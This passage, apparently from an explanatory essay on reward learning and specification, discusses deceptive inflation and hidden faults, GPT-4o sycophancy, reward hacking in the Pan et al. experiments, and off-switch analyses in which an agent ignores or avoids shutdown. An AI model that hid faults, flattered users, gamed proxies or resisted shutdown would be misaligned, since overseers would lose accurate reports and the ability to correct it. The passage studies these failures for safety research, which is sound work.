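If q is 0.1, an empty log looks worth 7 points and reporting faults earns 0, so the agent learns to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the agent gains approval by making the judge overestimate its results.

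Hiding faults no longer helps the agent once q rises above one third. But if q is 0.5, an empty log looks worth −5 even after a perfect night. The judge then rates the agent higher for sending a long report to prove that nothing went wrong, even if reading it lowers the night's value by 2 points, to 8. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent gives up real value so that the judge won't underestimate how well it did.

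They prove that at least one of these problems must appear whenever training on such judgements favours a policy that isn't truly best over one that is. The proof assumes that a given state of the process always looks the same to the judge, and that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, given what she believes. Real judges are less consistent, which probably makes these problems worse.

An obvious fix is to build the judge's limited view into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard method never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it in three of the tests, once through what they consider luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the judge's choices carried no information about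 how much worse suppressing them was. With a real judge, the designer would also have to estimate her beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes in that estimate do little harm, but only if the judge's choices contain enough information to determine the returns.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

People who use ChatGPT also judge answers with limited information, because they usually rate an answer before seeing the results of following its advice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

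The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful but can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier explanation in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Adding a reasonable reward can do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery raises user ratings by 0.3 points and lowers the main reward by 0.2. If user ratings have 20% of the weight and the main reward has 80%, flattery changes the total by 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, so training discourages it. With equal weights, flattery changes the total by 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05, so training encourages it.

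OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who liked it, and judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because the reward used the same ratings, this test was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with them. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI now says it should have paid more attention to them. Its account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from user ratings.

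The second case was less harmful but easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Two thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5% of responses, so goblins appeared nearly 80 times as often in its responses as in others.

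OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward for playful, nerdy style. Researchers compared answers to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher. The habit of using these words also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too.

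OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was learned from human judgements, so the case is not evidence about rewards learned that way in particular. But it illustrates a risk of fitting any reward to examples of a style. If many of the playful examples also mention goblins, a reward model trained on them may reward mentions of goblins as well as playfulness.

### Why more judgements may not settle the reward

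More examples can distinguish a reward for playfulness from a reward for mentioning goblins, since people can write playful answers that don't mention goblins. In other cases, no amount of data from the same process will distinguish two rewards.

Demonstrations leave the most doubt about what the reward is. Ng and Russell (2000) developed algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. But a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

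Comparisons carry more information. Skalse and colleagues (2023), whose result Lang and colleagues restate, proved that unlimited comparisons between whole runs determine the return of every possible run, up to a constant shared by all runs. This holds if people see everything and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. For example, if they choose run A over run B 73% of the time, A's return must be one point higher. The comparisons may not determine the reward at each step, but they determine the best policy for that process.

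However, they say nothing about runs that the process cannot produce. Suppose a single motor drives all the fans in the server hall, and the hottest server is always exactly 6 degrees warmer than the sensor. Its safe limit is 30 degrees. As before, let Eₜ be energy use, Tₜ the sensor reading and Hₜ the number of degrees by which the hottest server exceeds its limit. Two possible rewards are

r₁ = −Eₜ − max(0, Tₜ − 24)

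r₂ = −Eₜ − Hₜ

The server reaches 30 degrees exactly when the sensor reads 24, so r₁ and r₂ are equal at every moment of every run, and no number of comparisons could show which one the operator has in mind.

Then the operator installs fans that the agent can control one by one:

| Behaviour with the new fans | Eₜ | Tₜ | Hₜ | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fans at the same speed | 10 | 24 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
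| Far fans slowed | 6 | 24 | 8 | −6 | −14 |

Both rewards had a perfect record on the old equipment. Now an agent trained on r₁ slows the far fans and lets the servers there overheat, while one trained on r₂ keeps all the fans running.

Even within one process, the guarantee depends on its assumptions. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning w points. The risk is worth taking only if w is more than 10. But someone who compares the outcomes without error will always rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether w is 9 or 11, so her choices don't show how much better one outcome is than another.

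A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't, because she makes fewer of them when the difference in reward is large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she would wrongly prefer safety to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if w is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11. In principle, her error rate would show which value is right, though nobody is likely to collect enough comparisons to measure it. Asking her to compare the gamble itself with the safe action would be much quicker.

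Comparing clips of equal length also can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward for each step, even though that constant can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the agent now gains a point for every step and does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of variable length from their tasks.

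Human error causes a deeper difficulty. If the operator picks a clip in which a distant server overheats, she may not mind the overheating, or she may not have noticed it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) showed that, without further assumptions, people's behaviour isn't enough to learn both what they value and how they make choices. In the extreme case, someone who always picks the best option under a reward R makes the same choices as someone who always picks the worst option under −R, so observing more choices won't tell them apart.

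### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Showing people a wider range of situations helps most directly. A single comparison from a simulated hall with separate fans could favour r₂ over r₁, if the operator can see the temperature at the far racks. But the designer has to think of simulating those fans, and a simulator cannot cover every future change. Gathering comparisons throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did, adds new situations automatically, but only ones the agent can reach with its current equipment.

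The designer can also combine several kinds of feedback. If the operator once rejected a cheaper set of fans because they would have left the far racks hot, her decision supports r₂, although it adds nothing to the comparisons from the hall. Under reward-rational choice, the designer can treat the purchase as a choice between two options and combine it with the other evidence. The purchase is useful evidence because one of the options would have led to something that could never have occurred in the old hall.

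Researchers can also make assumptions about human error. They can reasonably assume that the operator doesn't always pick what she likes least, but more detailed assumptions are harder to justify. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that the Bradley-Terry formula may lead to poor inferences because it leaves out judges' particular irrationalities and biases.

Researchers can study those biases separately by giving people a task with a known reward. Knox and colleagues told their volunteers what each event in the delivery game was worth, so they could compare the volunteers' choices with those values. But people may make different mistakes in a server hall than with a delivery van, so the designer still has to assume that what she learned about their biases carries over.

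These methods can rule out many wrong rewards. I would start with varied situations because they require the fewest assumptions about how people think.

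## Acting when the reward is uncertain

Several rewards will usually fit a designer's judgements, however many are collected, and the agent must still act. Nearly every agent described so far optimises one reward as if it were certainly right. An agent can instead keep several candidate rewards, estimate how likely each is to be right, and account for how they differ when it chooses an action.

### The written reward as evidence

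Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere.

The agent first works out how the written reward r̃ would make it behave in the process the designer had in mind. Then it takes each candidate w for the true reward and calculates G(r̃, w), the return this behaviour would earn under w. If w is what the designer really wants, the chance that she would write r̃ is

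P(r̃ | w) = exp(β · G(r̃, w)) / Z(w)

The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that gives a high reward to everything would seem likely no matter what she wrote. For each candidate w, the agent takes the chance that she would write this reward if w were the true one, and multiplies it by the prior, the probability of w beforehand. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate given what she wrote.

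Return to the server hall before the operator bought separate fans, when the sensor and the hottest server always reached their limits together. Suppose she could have written r₁, which penalises energy and sensor readings above 24, or r₀, which penalises only energy. Under r₁ the agent runs the fans normally, uses 10 units of energy and keeps everything cool. Under r₀ it runs them at minimum speed, uses 4 units, and lets the sensor and the hottest server both exceed their limits by 10 degrees. She writes r₁. What she really wants could be r₁, r₀ or r₂, which penalises energy and the overheating of the hottest server. With β = 1 and equal priors, the results are:

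| What she really wants | Return if she writes r₁ | Return if she writes r₀ | Chance that she writes r₁ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | −10 | −14 | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| r₂ | −10 | −14 | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| r₀ | −10 | −4 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The agent can almost rule out r₀. But r₁ is no more likely than r₂, even though r₁ is exactly what she wrote, because both would have led to the same behaviour in the old hall.

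To calculate Z(w) exactly, the agent would have to find the best behaviour for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a shortcut in which the agent infers the reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that r̃ produces.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had not thought of. The experiment measured how often robots entered the lava, comparing one that took the written reward literally with others that inferred a posterior over the true reward and planned cautiously.

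In the easiest version, the robot had an indicator for lava. No training map contained lava, so every possible reward for it was equally consistent with the written reward, and the cautious robot went around it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every training cell, but one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. The literal robot tended to head for lava cells, while the cautious one preferred a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

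The hardest version had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and the researchers fitted the written reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. Inverse reward design still kept the robot off the lava about as well as in the easier tests. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The cautious robot learned from behaviour that was planned on the labels, so it struggled to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that explained this behaviour and to work out how uncertain that sum was.

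### Designing for one situation at a time

If a written reward is evidence about one situation, a designer could write a different reward for each situation and let the agent combine them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tried this with people recruited online in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. The agent multiplies the likelihoods of all the written rewards to get its posterior.

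Thirty people set reward weights for five grid worlds, and 60 others set them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each person did this twice, once with a separate reward for each environment and once with a single reward for all of them. Across the two studies, setting separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants had not seen, and participants found it much easier.

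Part of this gain could have come from the inference rather than from designing the rewards separately, so Ratner and colleagues also inferred a posterior from the single reward. That helped in the grid worlds, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

In follow-up tests with a wider range of grid worlds, the advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It mostly disappeared when every environment contained all five terrains, since the designer then had to balance all of them at once. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was not significant. The participants also saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that produced it, whereas a real designer has to decide on the path too.

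### Why averaging is not caution

Ratner and colleagues chose a path in a new environment by maximising the expected reward under the posterior. This makes the agent behave as if it were certain of the reward, although the method seems to take every candidate into account.

Let P(w) be the probability of candidate w and let r_w be its reward. The average reward is r̄ = Σ_w P(w) r_w. For any policy π,

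Σ_w P(w) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ r_w(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σ_w P(w) r_w(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̄(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The left side is the policy's expected return, averaged over the candidates, and the right side is its return under the single reward r̄. They are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both. The agent could replace the posterior with r̄ and act the same way. It treats a cell certainly worth −1 the same as a cell with an even chance of being worth +99 or −101.

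In the hall with separate fans, slowing the far ones earns a reward of −6 under r₁ and −14 under r₂, while running all the fans at the same speed earns −10 under both. Suppose the operator's other habits suggest a 60% chance that r₁ is correct. The average reward for slowing the far fans is then 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × (−14) = −9.2. This is better than −10, so the agent slows them, even though there is a 40% chance that the operator would hate this.

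The derivation depends on the agent maximising an average and on P(w) staying fixed while it acts. A cautious agent has to drop one of these conditions, either by giving bad cases more weight or by learning more about the reward before it commits.

### Planning for the bad cases

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small grid. Its method, QVIRL, infers a posterior over rewards from demonstrations. The agent knows the reward of every cell except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which would make sense whether or not the unknown cell is worth crossing. It then has to reach the goal from a corner where the short route goes through that cell.

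With the average reward, going through the unknown cell has a value of 8.0 and going round it 5.2, so the agent goes through. If the agent plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the value of going through drops to 2.7 and it goes round. Subtracting one standard deviation would leave about 5.35, and the agent would still go through. The demonstration doesn't determine how many standard deviations to subtract, so someone has to choose the number.

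A stricter rule plans for the worst candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two versions of it in Lavaland. The agent can look for the worst reward for a whole trajectory, meaning a complete run:

maximise min over w of Σₜ r_w(sₜ)

Or it can look for the worst reward at each step separately:

maximise Σₜ min over w of r_w(sₜ)

Suppose a robot can either cross a blue patch and a red patch or take a detour that loses it 12 points. Candidate reward function A subtracts 10 points for blue ground, and candidate B subtracts 10 for red.

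| Route | Under A | Under B | Worst case per trajectory | Worst case per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across both patches | −10 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Detour | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

The robot crosses under the trajectory rule and goes round under the step rule. The step rule looks too pessimistic here, since neither candidate reward penalises the crossing by 20. But an agent usually has only a sample of the plausible rewards, and that sample may not include one that penalises both colours.

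Suppose three new terrains are each dangerous under one plausible reward in ten, independently. In a sample of 50 rewards, each terrain is almost certain to be dangerous under at least one. The trajectory rule needs a single reward that makes all three dangerous, and there is only about a 5% chance that the sample contains one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in tests that taking the worst case at each step was substantially more robust, and they suspect this is why.

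Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward's zero is set, which makes no difference to an ordinary reward-maximising agent. Suppose actions 1 and 2 are worth 5 and 3 under reward A, and 0 and 2 under reward B. Action 2 has the better worst case. Adding 10 to both values under B does not change which action is better under B, but the worst cases become 5 for action 1 and 3 for action 2, so the worst-case agent now chooses action 1.

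The designer therefore has to give the candidate rewards a common reference point. If she sets the value of the starting position to zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

The agent can also settle on a single cautious reward before it starts. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a simulated ground robot in a village. If the demonstrations left the value of a terrain too uncertain, the robot used the lowest value it had considered; otherwise it used the average. It avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three tests. Planning with one reward also takes less computing power in the field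 than planning with many.

Planning cautiously can reduce expected return by more than it improves the worst cases. Bajgar and colleagues ran QVIRL on 100 random grids, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100 under the true reward. They compared planning on the average reward with a risk-averse version that maximised the average return over the worst tenth of cases. The risk-averse version lowered expected return under a reference posterior by 17 points and raised the worst-tenth average by less than one point, well within the margin of error. With a slower method that estimates the posterior more accurately, risk aversion lowered expected return by about 4 points and raised the worst-tenth average by about 2.

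Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL estimates the posterior's average better than its extremes, which a risk-averse agent relies on. An older method, AVRIL, did far worse. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only about half of the states.

### Asking where a mistake would cost most

In the server hall, asking the operator whether she minds hot servers at the far end would help the agent more than any amount of cautious planning. The agent could then slow the fans if she doesn't mind and leave them alone if she does. With a 60% probability on r₁, the average reward would be 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × (−10) = −7.6, which is better than the −9.2 or −10 the agent would average without asking. But people have limited patience, so the agent has to choose which questions to ask.

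Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent unsure of the reward should ask for help where it might lose the most, rather than where it is least sure what to do. Their method, ActiveVaR, samples rewards from the posterior and finds the best policy for the most likely one. For each state, it calculates how much return that policy would lose under every sampled reward, and takes a high percentile of those losses, such as the 95th. The agent asks a person what to do in the state where this percentile is highest, updates the posterior and repeats until the highest value falls below a limit that the designer has set.

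Suppose the agent is evenly split over which of two similar fans to run, and it loses 1 point if it chooses wrong. It is also 90% sure that it is allowed to slow the far fans, but it loses 100 points if it is wrong. If it asks about the choice it is least sure of, it will ask about the similar fans. Under ActiveVaR, it will ask about the far fans instead, because the 95th percentile of the loss there is 100 points.

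In a grid-world example, a method based only on uncertainty used its second query on a state next to a blue cell, although every route from that side of the grid crossed blue cells. ActiveVaR queried a yellow cell, where the answer could change the route. It also gives the designer a meaningful stopping point. But the percentile misses rare disasters. If the agent were 96% sure about the far fans, the 95th percentile of the loss would be zero, and it would not make a query.

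An agent has to act while it waits for answers about its reward. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. The agent collects a batch of environments it encounters during deployment and asks which of several rewards works best in each. Meanwhile, it plans for the worst case or subtracts a penalty for variance. Liampas tested the method only on small grids, but acting cautiously while collecting environments to ask about is sensible for any agent that keeps encountering new situations.

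### Deferring and the off switch

An assistance game models this exchange. A person and an agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent can learn from anything the person does. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), switching the agent off is the most informative thing the person can do.

The agent is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be negative. It can act at once and disable its off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

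Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A person who always judges correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges correctly, the agent never does worse by leaving the switch alone and waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative, because waiting gives it information about the sign of U.

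Now suppose she makes a mistake with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The value of waiting falls to 2 when e is 0.4. Above that, the agent expects to do better by ignoring her. At e = 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth 1. An agent that regards being switched off as a random event therefore has no reason to allow it.

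If the agent believes with probability q that the action is good, and q is above one half, the same calculation gives a limit of e = 1 − q. The agent should defer as long as she makes fewer mistakes than it would make by acting. An agent that is 99% sure has reason to override anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions, so the agent defers less as it learns. This is right for a self-driving car carrying a toddler, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a passenger who should not have an off switch, but it is alarming if the agent is wrong to be 99% sure.

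People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 10, she is wrong about 27% of the time when the stakes are 10 points, and about one time in 22,000 when they are 100.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises this formula as typically unrealistic, and works out what the agent will do for any pattern of beliefs and errors. The agent's choice depends on only five statistics. The basic trade-off remains that an agent has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what people want and knows that they are irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also starts from this trade-off.

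### When the agent's model is wrong

All of these results assume that the agent's beliefs about the reward are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if they are not. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

In his example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 points half the time and −50 the other half. Only the person knows which value applies, so the agent should follow her advice. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the agent calculate +54 instead of −50. A faulty agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 points, both more than the safe action, so nothing she tells it about the situation can change its choice. It ignores an order to shut down for the same reason.

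In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and the risky action is harmful. Those cases lower the average result by 2.5 points, and everything else can raise it by at most 2, so the person instructing the agent would be better off without it, whatever instructions she gives.

If the programmers hard-code the agent to stop on command, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working agent earns 1 point before it stops and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty agent may find a way to avoid every state in which she can press the button. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then even a working agent shuts down and achieves nothing. Carey also tries rewarding the agent with exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down, but then it will avoid the button if doing so brings even the slightest benefit.

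One reply is to have the agent allow for errors in its own code. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to a sign error. Suppose also that the person would order a shutdown 1% of the time if the code were right and 50% of the time if it were wrong. After such an order, the probability of an error is 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 85%. The risky action is then worth at most 0.85 × (−50) + 0.15 × 54, or about −34, so the agent shuts down.

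Carey answers that the designers would have to think of every error that could matter. A wrong prior or a wrong discount factor can do the same damage as a wrong sign, and no agent can reason about all possible worlds and all possible values. He adds that people need a shutdown button for cases where the other safeguards have failed.

Milli and colleagues suggested another check in 2017, in which the agent obeys for a while and compares the orders it receives with those its model predicts. If the predictions are poor, the model is probably wrong. This should catch a sign error that affects everyday decisions. In the old server hall, though, r₁ and r₂ predict the same orders every day, so the check would pass and the problem would appear only with the new fans.

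Carey makes the stronger case about the stop button. Uncertainty about the reward gives an agent a reason to listen to people in ordinary use, but the stop mechanism should depend on as little of the agent's reasoning as possible. He suggests relying on one small module that engineers can verify, though his example shows that they must also keep the agent from avoiding it.

Assistance games also used to be too hard to solve for anything but small problems. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues presented in 2025, helps people build in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they have. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and people who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish. But every goal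 in the game is an arrangement of blocks, so the true goal is always among the candidates. This avoids the worst of Carey's problem, but few real tasks have this property.

### Several reward models instead of one

A full posterior is hard to calculate for a large neural network, but developers can approximate one with an ensemble of reward models trained on the same judgements from different random starting points. The models may disagree about scores that the judgements do not determine. Luo and colleagues similarly used disagreement between networks to keep their cooling plants within limits.

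Suppose three reward models score three ways of running the server hall for a night:

| Behaviour | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Switching the fans on and off rapidly | 0.3, 3.5, 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Letting the far racks overheat unseen | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

An agent trained on the second or third model alone might learn to switch the fans rapidly, and so might one trained to choose between the first two behaviours by their average score. An agent that uses the lowest score prefers normal running, because the high scores for rapid switching were accidents of training that not all the models shared.

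Using the lowest of the three models' scores doesn't help with the overheating racks. The people who made the judgements couldn't see them, so all three models learned to rate nights when the racks overheat as excellent. Their scores agree closely, so they count as reliable by the ensemble's measure. Adding 50 more models trained on the same judgements wouldn't change that.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found both effects in language models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But they did not eliminate it, because the members shared some errors. An ensemble is therefore useful against accidental errors, but correcting the shared ones requires someone to show the operator the far racks.

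### Too much caution, and too few candidates

An agent that avoids whatever it has not seen will also avoid good things, since no planning rule can tell unseen good things from unseen bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their lava robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to this problem. In the random grids, Bajgar and colleagues found that the truly best policy looked poor under the posterior, especially in its worst tenth of cases, because the policy passed straight through states that the demonstrations had not covered.

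It is harder to notice when the right reward is missing from the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and warn that these could fail if the robot described terrain by its colour values. Suppose black ground and white ground are safe and grey ground is deadly. Grey is halfway between black and white in every colour channel, so any weighted sum gives it the average of their rewards. Once the robot knows that black and white are safe, every candidate reward rates grey as safe too, so a robot that plans for the worst case will still cross it.

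The assumptions about people can be just as wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) analyses how far the assumed link between behaviour and reward can depart from the real one before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The inference is highly sensitive to many plausible errors, including errors about the discount factor and how the process works. Every model of human behaviour will contain some error, so it will be hard to guarantee that the inferred reward is reliable.

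When Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL wrong figures for how reliably an expert picks the best action, slightly underestimating this reliability did less harm than overestimating it.

The server-hall operator also cares about wear on the fans, which neither r₁ nor r₂ includes. Both penalize changing the fans' speed every minute only for the energy it uses. An agent that considers only those two rewards assigns no probability to wear mattering, so it has no reason to be careful or to ask about it. If the operator switches the agent off because the bearings are failing, it can only infer that she is worried about heat or has made a mistake.

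## How stronger optimisation enlarges a specification error

An agent whose reward leaves out wear on the fans may do no harm for years. If it can only choose between two speeds once an hour, it changes speed too rarely to damage the bearings. A more capable agent could adjust the speed every minute to match the load, which would save a little more energy but ruin the bearings. Both agents have the same faulty reward, but the second does more damage because it is better at finding behaviour that scores well.

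Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who know a subject usually get better marks, but a student under enough pressure may cheat, which raises the mark without adding knowledge.

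### Why the highest scores mislead

Picking whatever scores highest favours behaviour whose score is too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect for a proxy that equals the true reward plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, behaviour that scores x has an expected true reward of

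x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If true reward and error each have a standard deviation of 1, half of any score is error on average. The best of 1,000 behaviours scores about 4.6 but has a true reward of about 2.3. The expected true reward still rises with the score, so stronger selection does no harm.

The true reward falls when optimisation reaches behaviour unlike anything the proxy was fitted to. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison a reward model learned from, the model may score longer answers higher without limit. An agent trained on that model will then write answers far longer than anyone wants, a problem Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments. An operator who checks her proxy against a thousand ordinary nights is therefore testing it under the conditions where it is least likely to fail.

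Even a small error in the reward can ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple process in which the designer slightly rewards a step towards the goal, as reward shaping often does. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, and the agent then needs about 1,000 steps to get another chance. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points per step. If the designer adds 5 points for every step spent at a useful staging post, the agent earns more by staying there forever than by pursuing the goal.

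### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated processes to test whether more capable agents do more damage with the same faulty reward. In the first, an agent drives some of the cars on a highway among simulated human drivers. In the second, it sets the level of social distancing during an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

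The researchers wrote a true reward for each process and nine faulty proxies, which had wrong weights, wrong measures or too narrow a scope. They trained agents on the proxies, varying the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored the agents on the true reward.

| Process | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Sudden shift? |
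|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
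| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward as networks grew, four of them with a sudden shift. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights had this effect, compared with four of the five with a wrong measure or scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because a badly weighted proxy still gives the agent some reward for every aim.

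The clearest shift came in a task where cars had to merge onto a highway and the proxy rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, slowing the others slightly, while agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

This scores well because the average speed can rise even when one car stops. Suppose 20 cars, one of them merging, all travel at 80 km/h. If the merging car stops and the other 19 speed up to 90, the average rises from 80 to 85.5. On a 10-kilometre trip, the other 19 drivers each save 50 seconds, but the merging driver never arrives.

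In the epidemic task, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At those prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

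These two cases are weaker evidence than the traffic one because whether the true reward fell depends on whose objective the researchers used to define it. Many health officials would prefer early restrictions, and many patients would pay for the safer treatment.

In Riverraid, greater capability helped. The true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies, but one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally shot less, but they flew better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. A proxy that seems opposed to the objective can therefore still lead to it. However, some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.

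Network size is only one kind of capability, so the researchers varied three others:

- **Training time:** With the Riverraid proxy that underpenalised jerky movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. Larger networks had not caused this problem.
- **Precision of actions:** In traffic, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant.
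- **Quality of observations:** In the epidemic, more testing gave the agent better information. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell slightly.

In the last two experiments, someone watching only the proxy would have seen nothing wrong. Checking its correlation with the true reward might not have helped either. Over 30 runs of each policy they checked, Pan and colleagues usually found a strong positive correlation between the two, even for proxies that led to reward hacking. The correlation was lower after training than near the beginning, but still high. Of the four cases they examined, only the merging task with average speed had a negative correlation.

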